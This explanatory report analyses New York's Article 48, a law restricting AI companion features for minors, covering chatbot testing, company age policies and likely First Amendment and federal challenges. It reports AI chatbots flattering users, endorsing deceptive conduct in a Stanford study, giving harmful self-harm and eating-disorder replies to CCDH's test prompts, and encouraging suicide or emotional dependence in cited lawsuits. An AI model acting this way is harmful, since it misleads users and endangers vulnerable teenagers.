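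Common Sense Media tested ChatGPT after OpenAI introduced parental controls in 2025. It rated the product "High Risk" overall and "Unacceptable Risk" for mental health support. Torney and Radesky wrote their questions about the new teenage version before they could test it, and the group criticized its protections later, in October 2026. Common Sense Media helped develop the law, so it is not neutral, but it has tested these products from teenage accounts, as an investigator would.

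In 2025, before ChatGPT had age prediction or a teenage version, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, sent it 60 prompts about subjects such as self-harm, eating disorders and substance abuse, 20 times each. The group judged 53% of the 1,200 replies harmful. It designed the prompts to draw out dangerous answers, so the figure does not describe a typical conversation.

A team led by Myra Cheng at Stanford University produced the best-known measurement of sycophancy, also in 2025. The researchers gave 11 leading models questions in which people described their own conduct, then compared the replies with those from humans. The models endorsed the users' actions about 50% more often than humans did, including in some cases that involved deception or manipulation. The people in those questions were mostly adults seeking advice, and newer models have replaced the ones tested.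 The study still matters for New York because it found the same tendency in several companies' products, which suggests that the cause is how companies train chatbots rather than one company's design.

A useful test for Article 48 would need a different design. Investigators would open accounts in New York for a 13-year-old, a 17-year-old and an adult who has not passed an age check. They would send each account the same mix of good and poor schoolwork and have several people judge whether the chatbot's praise was deserved. They would also tell the chatbot a personal fact, wait a day and see whether it used that fact. They would repeat every conversation to see whether bad replies recur. A company could run the same test before January 1.

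### Other companies

Most of the policies below predate the passage of Article 48, and companies often revise them, so parents should check the current terms.

Character.AI has come closest to barring minors. In October 2025 it announced that it would end open-ended conversations with its characters for users under 18 by November 25, while keeping other activities for them, such as interactive stories. For users the company knows to be minors, this removed the part of the product most likely to break New York's law. The company would still have to check that users in New York are adults before giving them characters that claim to be human. Its bankruptcy also leaves the policy's future uncertain.

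In January 2026, Meta said it would suspend teenagers' access to AI characters on its apps until it had built a new version with parental controls. Teenagers could still use Meta AI, its general assistant, which also appears to fit the definition of a covered AI companion. The suspension deals with the most obvious simulated relationships but leaves questions about the assistant's praise, opinions and memory.

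Google allows teenagers to use Gemini, and in May 2025 it began to open the chatbot to children under 13 whose parents manage their accounts through Family Link, its parental control service. Parents can turn Gemini off. Family Link makes it easier for Google to identify children, because a parent has already supplied the child's age. It also means that Google actually knows these users are minors, so all of New York's restrictions apply to them.

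Anthropic requires users of its Claude app to be at least 18. In December 2025, it said that its systems flag users who say in conversation that they are minors, and that it disables their accounts if a review confirms this. It was also developing ways to detect less direct signs of age. But New Yorkers who have only stated that they are over 18 still count as unchecked under Article 48, so Anthropic would have to add a permitted age check or restrict Claude for them.

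xAI has taken a more permissive approach. Its 2025 terms allowed teenagers aged 13 to 17 to use its chatbot, Grok, with a parent's permission. In July 2025 the company released Ani, an animated companion that flirts with users. A character of that kind conflicts with several of New York's prohibitions at once, so xAI would have to keep it from every New Yorker who had not passed an age check.

Snap's chatbot, My AI, is built into Snapchat, which many teenagers use to talk to their friends. Since January 2024, parents have been able to use Snapchat's Family Center to stop My AI from responding to their child. As with OpenAI's controls, this protects only children whose parents have set it up, but Article 48 requires Snap to withhold the unsafe features from all children.

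## Could a lawsuit or the federal government stop enforcement?

A lawsuit or the federal government could stop enforcement, but neither had done so by December 6, 2026. Searches up to that date found no suit against Article 48 or announcement of one, though a suit could have been filed without news coverage. The most likely threat is a First Amendment suit by a technology trade group. It would have a good chance of blocking the bans on flattery and opinions, but a much lower chance of blocking the bans on sexual content and encouragement of self-harm.

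### The suits already filed against New York

NetChoice, the trade group that has opposed New York's age checks, sued the state twice in November 2026 over other laws. On November 13 it challenged a law that requires mental health warnings on social media. *NetChoice Sues New York* (Foster, 2026) describes that law as forcing websites to act as the state's "mouthpieces". On November 23 NetChoice asked a federal court to block the SAFE for Kids Act. According to *NetChoice sues to block New York’s social media feed rules* (2026), NetChoice argues that the act interferes with how platforms arrange speech and burdens the privacy of adults who want personalized feeds.

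The November 23 suit could affect Article 48, which takes its permitted age checks from the SAFE rules. If a judge blocked those rules, chatbot operators would probably still have to check ages, because section 1804(1) sets its own standard, a "reasonable age assurance method", for as long as the SAFE rules are "not in effect". But an order that only barred the attorney general from enforcing the rules might leave them technically in effect, making it unclear which standard applied. An operator would probably satisfy both standards if it offered a certified method and a second one that didn't require government ID.

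The lack of a suit against Article 48 so far means little. NetChoice's *New York’s Final SAFE for Kids Rules Cement an Unconstitutional Censorship Regime* condemned the final SAFE rules the day after their release in July, but NetChoice then took almost four months to sue. Hochul signed Article 48 less than six weeks ago. Companies may also be waiting to see whether lawmakers amend or postpone the law, though that is a guess.

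An operator can sue to challenge the law before being penalised if it shows that it wants to do something the law forbids and faces a credible threat of enforcement. If the attorney general sues first, the operator can raise the same arguments as a defence.

### What the industry objects to

The trade group Tech:NYC has come closest to threatening a lawsuit. According to Brinsa, it predicted restrictions on tutoring, homework help and coding tools, and said the law's vague language raises First Amendment concerns. No copy of the group's own statement on Article 48 was found, so its legal reasoning is unknown.

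When Hochul signed the RAISE Act, Tech:NYC (2025) welcomed it, saying it largely matched California's law and so reduced the "patchwork" of state rules. Article 48 adds to that patchwork, because no California law bans flattery.

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) made a more detailed case when it asked Hochul in July to veto the bill. CCIA's *S 9051/A 10379* (2026) argued that the bill would effectively eliminate tutoring that adapts to the student, creative writing tools, and special education tools that use emotion to motivate learners. It also warned that minors might turn to foreign companion apps beyond the reach of American courts. The law still includes a ban on encouraging users "to self-isolate," which CCIA said could cover ordinary public health advice, such as telling a teenager with an infectious disease to stay at home.

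Other parts of the letter criticize wording that lawmakers had already changed. For example, the letter quotes a ban on flattery that takes priority over "the user's safety", but the enacted text doesn't have that limit. The change strengthens the association's complaint about vagueness, because the flattery no longer has to be connected to any danger.

A law can be clumsy and still be constitutional, so a challenger would have to turn these complaints into a legal claim.

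### Is a chatbot's reply protected speech?

No appeals court is known to have settled this question. The free-speech group FIRE, writing about earlier New York measures, argues that the First Amendment bars the government from regulating chatbot speech it considers misleading or harmful, "just as it does with any other expression". NetChoice makes a similar argument about new media in general. Its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) against Nebraska's social media law describes the law as part of a long history of attempts to restrict media for the sake of minors, including books, films, rock music and video games.

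The most useful precedent for a chatbot company is *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), in which the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors. The Court treated games as protected speech even though their output, like a chatbot's, depends on what the user does.

The state can answer that people wrote everything a game character says, whereas nobody at OpenAI chooses the words of a particular reply. Justice Amy Coney Barrett suggested in her concurrence in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about how platforms moderate posts, that a company's claim to be expressing itself may weaken when it hands those decisions to an AI system. Judge Conway had similar doubts in the Florida case against Character.AI and declined at an early stage to hold that the chatbot's output was speech.

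But the First Amendment also protects people's right to receive information, whether or not a machine can speak. A 16-year-old who asks a chatbot for the arguments for and against a war is seeking information, and so is an adult who asks the same question but declines an age check. So a court will probably find that the amendment covers at least some of what Article 48 restricts.

### Content or product design?

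The state would do best to label the law product regulation, because states can regulate a product's design much more freely than they can regulate speech. Lawmakers wrote the law with that in mind, calling every item on the list a "design feature".

The label is doubtful because nine of the twelve items prohibit a chatbot from generating certain "outputs", and an investigator has to read those outputs to know whether they break the law. Under *Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2015), a law that applies based on what a message says is normally "content-based". Some items even depend on the view expressed. For example, a chatbot may argue against drug use but may not endorse it.

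The Supreme Court's 2026 decision in *Chiles v. Salazar* makes it harder for New York to argue that its law regulates something other than speech. A counsellor challenged Colorado's ban on conversion therapy for minors, and the Court treated the ban as a regulation of speech because her therapy consisted of talking. NetChoice (2026) relies on the decision in a complaint against Minnesota's warning labels. New York would reply that a chatbot, unlike a licensed counsellor, is not a person with views of its own, so the dispute would again be about whether chatbot output is speech.

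The limit on memory looks most like a rule about design, because it restricts what information the system uses regardless of what it replies. Even this limit might still be struck down, since the Supreme Court held in *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011) that limiting how companies use data can also burden speech.

### Which test would a judge apply?

The level of scrutiny the court applies will probably decide the case. Strict scrutiny normally applies to content-based laws, and few laws survive it. The state must prove that it has a compelling interest and that no less restrictive measure would serve that interest. Under intermediate scrutiny, the interest only has to be important, and the law may not burden substantially more speech than necessary.

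New York will rely on *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, which the Supreme Court decided 6–3 in June 2025. The Court upheld a Texas law that required websites to verify visitors' ages if more than a third of their material was sexual and harmful to minors. It applied intermediate scrutiny and reasoned that minors have no right to see such material, that a state may therefore demand proof of age, and that the inconvenience to adults is a side effect of enforcing a valid limit.

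That reasoning fits the ban on sexually explicit output well but not the ban on flattery, because minors have a right to hear a compliment or an opinion. A challenger would say that Article 48 makes adults prove their age to get speech that the state could not keep even from children. The state could answer that *Paxton* approved age checks as an ordinary way to protect minors, and that an adult who passes one loses nothing.

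If strict scrutiny applied, a court would examine the state's evidence closely. In *Brown*, California offered studies that linked violent games to aggression, and the Court rejected them because they showed correlation, not causation. The survey behind New York's law did not measure mental health. The lawsuits over teenagers' deaths are more relevant, but they mostly concern emotional dependence and encouragement of suicide, so they give little support for restricting milder statements, such as an algebra tutor saying "I like this answer."

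A judge would also ask whether milder measures would have been enough. New York could have limited the law to apps built to simulate a relationship, let parents consent to memory features, or covered flattery only when it endangers the user. The first draft included that limit on the flattery rule, so the state would have to explain why it was not enough.

### NetChoice's record elsewhere

Decisions since *Paxton* point both ways, and none of those below binds a federal judge in New York.

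- In August 2025 the Supreme Court let Mississippi enforce age checks and parental consent on social media during an appeal. Justice Brett Kavanaugh agreed with the result but wrote that the law was probably unconstitutional.
- In September 2025 the federal appeals court for the western states let most of California's law on addictive feeds stand. It blocked a requirement to hide counts of "likes" by default.
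- In November 2025 the appeals court that covers Florida let the state enforce its limits on children's social media accounts while the case continued. It treated the law as neutral about content.
- A federal judge blocked Colorado's social media warnings, which Law360's *NetChoice Sues To Halt NY's Social Media Warning Law* describes as similar to New York's. Colorado's appeal reached the appeals court in December 2025.

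The California ruling is probably the most useful to both sides. The court declined to strike down the whole law at once because whether a feed is expressive depends on how a particular company's algorithm works. *Moody* had already made such challenges harder by requiring courts to weigh a law's lawful uses against its unlawful ones. A group that challenged all of Article 48 would have to account for its ban on promoting suicide as well as its ban on praise. Its lawyers would do better to challenge the provisions one at a time, or to sue on behalf of a particular company with evidence about its product.

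TikTok and other companies have since brought their own cases against the California law. New York Attorney General James's office wrote the *Brief for the States of New York et al. as Amici Curiae* in those cases, so it has already worked on this kind of dispute. Biometric Update's *NetChoice keeps fighting Arkansas efforts to regulate youth access to social media* reports that 33 states and the District of Columbia backed Arkansas on appeal in December 2025 and accused the platforms of using NetChoice to fight every attempt to regulate them.

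The comparison with social media laws is limited because those laws mostly regulate accounts, feeds and warnings around other people's posts, while Article 48 regulates what an AI companion says. This strengthens the claim that Article 48 targets content. However, because a machine produces the words, the claim that they are speech is weaker.

### Is the law too vague to enforce?

Constitutional due process requires a law to give ordinary people fair notice of what it forbids and to set standards clear enough to prevent arbitrary enforcement. Courts tolerate more vagueness in business regulation than in criminal law, but less where speech is at stake, because people who are unsure what a law forbids will avoid lawful speech too. Article 48 is a civil law that regulates business but also restricts speech, so each side can cite part of this doctrine.

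The vagueness objection applies to only some items. The phrase "more than twelve hours previously" is clear, but the bans on flattery and on content that goes "beyond a direct response" to a user's emotions are much harder to apply. An operator that misinterprets them faces penalties even if it made an honest mistake.

NetChoice made this argument against an Arkansas ban on social media practices that "evoke" addiction. "What is 'addictive' to some minors may not be addictive to others," it argued in its lawsuit (Insurance Journal, 2025). A federal judge blocked that law in December 2025, partly because the ban was too vague. The term "flattery" is open to the same challenge, since the same remark can flatter one student and accurately describe another's work.

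The state does have a good answer on sycophancy. AI companies use the word themselves and publish tests for it, and OpenAI withdrew a model update because of it, so the companies can hardly claim not to know what it means. But those tests measure a model's average tendency over many replies, and a company may understand that tendency without being able to tell whether one sentence is unlawful. The state would therefore have a stronger defense if it conceded that a "design feature" is a repeated tendency of the product, even though that reading would make cases harder to prove.

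Regulations could fix much of the problem. In *Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), the Supreme Court said that judges should consider any limiting interpretation offered by a state court or enforcement agency. A rule under section 1803 could define flattery as praise that the user's work does not support and confirm that advice to stay at home with measles is lawful.

The attorney general has not proposed a rule clarifying the definition, so a judge who heard a challenge in January would have only the statute to read. An informal promise to sue only the worst offenders would carry little weight, because in *United States v. Stevens* (2010) the Supreme Court refused to uphold a law merely because the government promised to use it responsibly. A clearer definition would also not answer the separate objection that the state may not ban flattery at all.

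### Section 230 and interstate commerce

Section 230 is a weak defence for an operator whose own model writes the replies. It covers information from "another" provider, and a company that creates content even in part counts as a provider of it. The defence might help in narrow cases, such as when a chatbot quotes a web page word for word. It might also help a service whose users write the characters' personalities, although the model would still write the conversation.

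The interstate commerce argument rests on the Constitution, which gives Congress power over trade between states. Courts read this as a limit on state laws that discriminate against outsiders or burden that trade excessively. Article 48 treats New York companies and outside companies alike, and the New York State Senate's text excludes users who are physically outside the state. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld a California law on pork sales even though nearly all the farmers it affected were in other states, so the cost of adapting a national product is not enough to defeat a state law.

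An operator would have a better argument against an order to destroy a model that people use in all fifty states, but that would be a reason to narrow the order rather than strike down the law.

### President Trump's order

On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws that the administration considers burdensome. It cannot cancel Article 48. Only Congress, or a federal agency using power that Congress gave it, can override a valid state law. The order instead directs federal officials to put pressure on states:

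- The Justice Department was to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department was to publish a list of burdensome state laws within 90 days and withhold some broadband funding from states that have them.
- White House advisers were to draft a federal law that would override conflicting state laws.

The order's exception for state child safety laws is narrower than many summaries imply. The advisers may not propose overriding those laws in their draft legislation, but the order does not extend that limit to the task force. The Justice Department could therefore sue over Article 48 without defying the order, though it would have to argue publicly that chatbots should be allowed to flatter children. It would also need a legal ground, most likely interstate commerce or the First Amendment, and New York could respond with the same arguments it would use against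 a company.

The department set up its task force in January 2026. In April it joined a suit by Elon Musk's company xAI against Colorado's law on discrimination by AI systems, so it is willing to go to court. The task force is not known to have acted against Article 48. The Commerce list was due in March, seven months before Hochul signed the law, so a list published on time could not have included it.

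Politics may matter as much as the order's text. Levy reported at the signing that Trump had warned states not to regulate AI, and that governors accept that Washington has more power than they do to address AI's threats.

### Bills in Congress

Congress could end the dispute but has so far declined to. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill, partly because senators worried about its effect on state child safety laws. That December, supporters of a ban failed to add one to the annual defence bill.

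In March 2026 the White House recommended a federal law that would let states keep "generally applicable" laws that protect children, such as bans on child sexual abuse material. Article 48 is meant to protect children, but it may not qualify because it applies only to AI.

Federal child safety bills could also displace New York's law. The SAFE Bots Act, introduced in the House in December 2025, would require chatbots to tell minors that the chatbot is not human, among other duties, and would stop states from regulating the same matters. This could replace New York's twelve prohibitions with a few disclosure requirements. A bill that set only a minimum standard would leave Article 48 in force, so each bill's effect on New York depends on its clause on state laws.

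No federal law is known to override Article 48, though no reliable account was found of where each bill stood in early December 2026. Levy wrote in late October that Congress was doing little to regulate AI. The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill that has not passed by then must be reintroduced. Article 48 will therefore almost certainly take effect before Congress could replace it, unless lawmakers attach a provision overriding it to a year-end bill.

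### What a preliminary injunction would do

A challenger would ask for a preliminary injunction to stop the attorney general from enforcing some or all of Article 48 until the case ended. In speech cases, the challenger's chance of winning usually matters most, because courts treat even a short loss of First Amendment rights as harm that money cannot repair. But a challenger who is likely to win may be denied an injunction. In the Mississippi case, Kavanaugh thought NetChoice would probably win and still voted to let the state enforce its law.

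A suit filed now might not get a ruling before January 1, which is less than four weeks away. The judge could issue a temporary order blocking enforcement for a few weeks, or the attorney general could agree not to enforce the law until a hearing. States often agree to this to avoid a rushed defence.

An injunction might not cover every operator. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court held that federal judges generally may not give relief to people who are not part of the case. If NetChoice won, the order would protect its members, but a small companion app that isn't a member would still have to comply. Even a protected company would take a risk by ignoring the law, because courts have not settled whether a state can later seek penalties for what a company did during an injunction if an appeals court overturns it.

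An injunction also would not affect Article 47, section 349 or families' negligence suits, though families could rely less confidently on a breach of Article 48 as evidence.

### If part of the law falls

Under the severability clause in section 2 of the act, if a court finds any "clause, sentence, paragraph, subdivision, section or part" invalid, the rest remains in force. New York courts also ask whether the legislature would have wanted to keep what is left. Lawmakers voted unanimously for this bill, and they would very likely have wanted to keep its ban on sexual content even without the flattery provision. Each item in the list also has its own letter and makes sense without the others, so a judge could strike out (d) without rewriting anything.

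The table gives a rough prediction for each group of features, assuming that a court treats chatbot output as speech.

| Features | Main difficulty for the state | Chance of surviving |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual content (l) | Few, since *Paxton* fits well | Very good |
| Suicide, self-harm, disordered eating, drugs and alcohol (i) | Depends on the view expressed | Good |
| Secrecy, isolation and avoiding help (j) | Covers some harmless advice | Fair to good |
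| Claiming to be human (a); deceiving minors (g) | Covers role-play that fools nobody | Good for deception, poor for role-play |
| Older personal information (f) | No exception for safety or parental consent | Fair |
| Engagement over guardrails (k) | Unclear wording | Fair |
| Relationships, opinions, flattery and emotional questions (b) to (e) | Restricts ordinary speech; vague in places | Poor, except for simulated romance |
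| Features added by rule (h) | None until the attorney general makes a rule | Too early to judge |

Even the ban on promoting suicide could be challenged. In 2014, in the case of a former nurse who had urged people online to kill themselves, Minnesota's highest court struck down a state ban on encouraging or advising suicide but upheld the ban on assisting it. New York's provision covers only children and users whose age hasn't been checked, which gives the state a stronger interest than Minnesota had. A judge could also uphold the ban but read "promotion" narrowly enough to exclude a chatbot's summary of *Romeo and Juliet*.

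Losing the age check would damage the law most. If a court struck out only section 1801(1)(b), the bans would remain, but an operator could comply by never asking users' ages. A judge could avoid that result by allowing age checks for sexual content, which *Paxton* supports, but forbidding them for flattery and opinions. The severability clause mentions parts of the text, not particular uses of it, but judges regularly limit how a state may apply a law without striking out any words.
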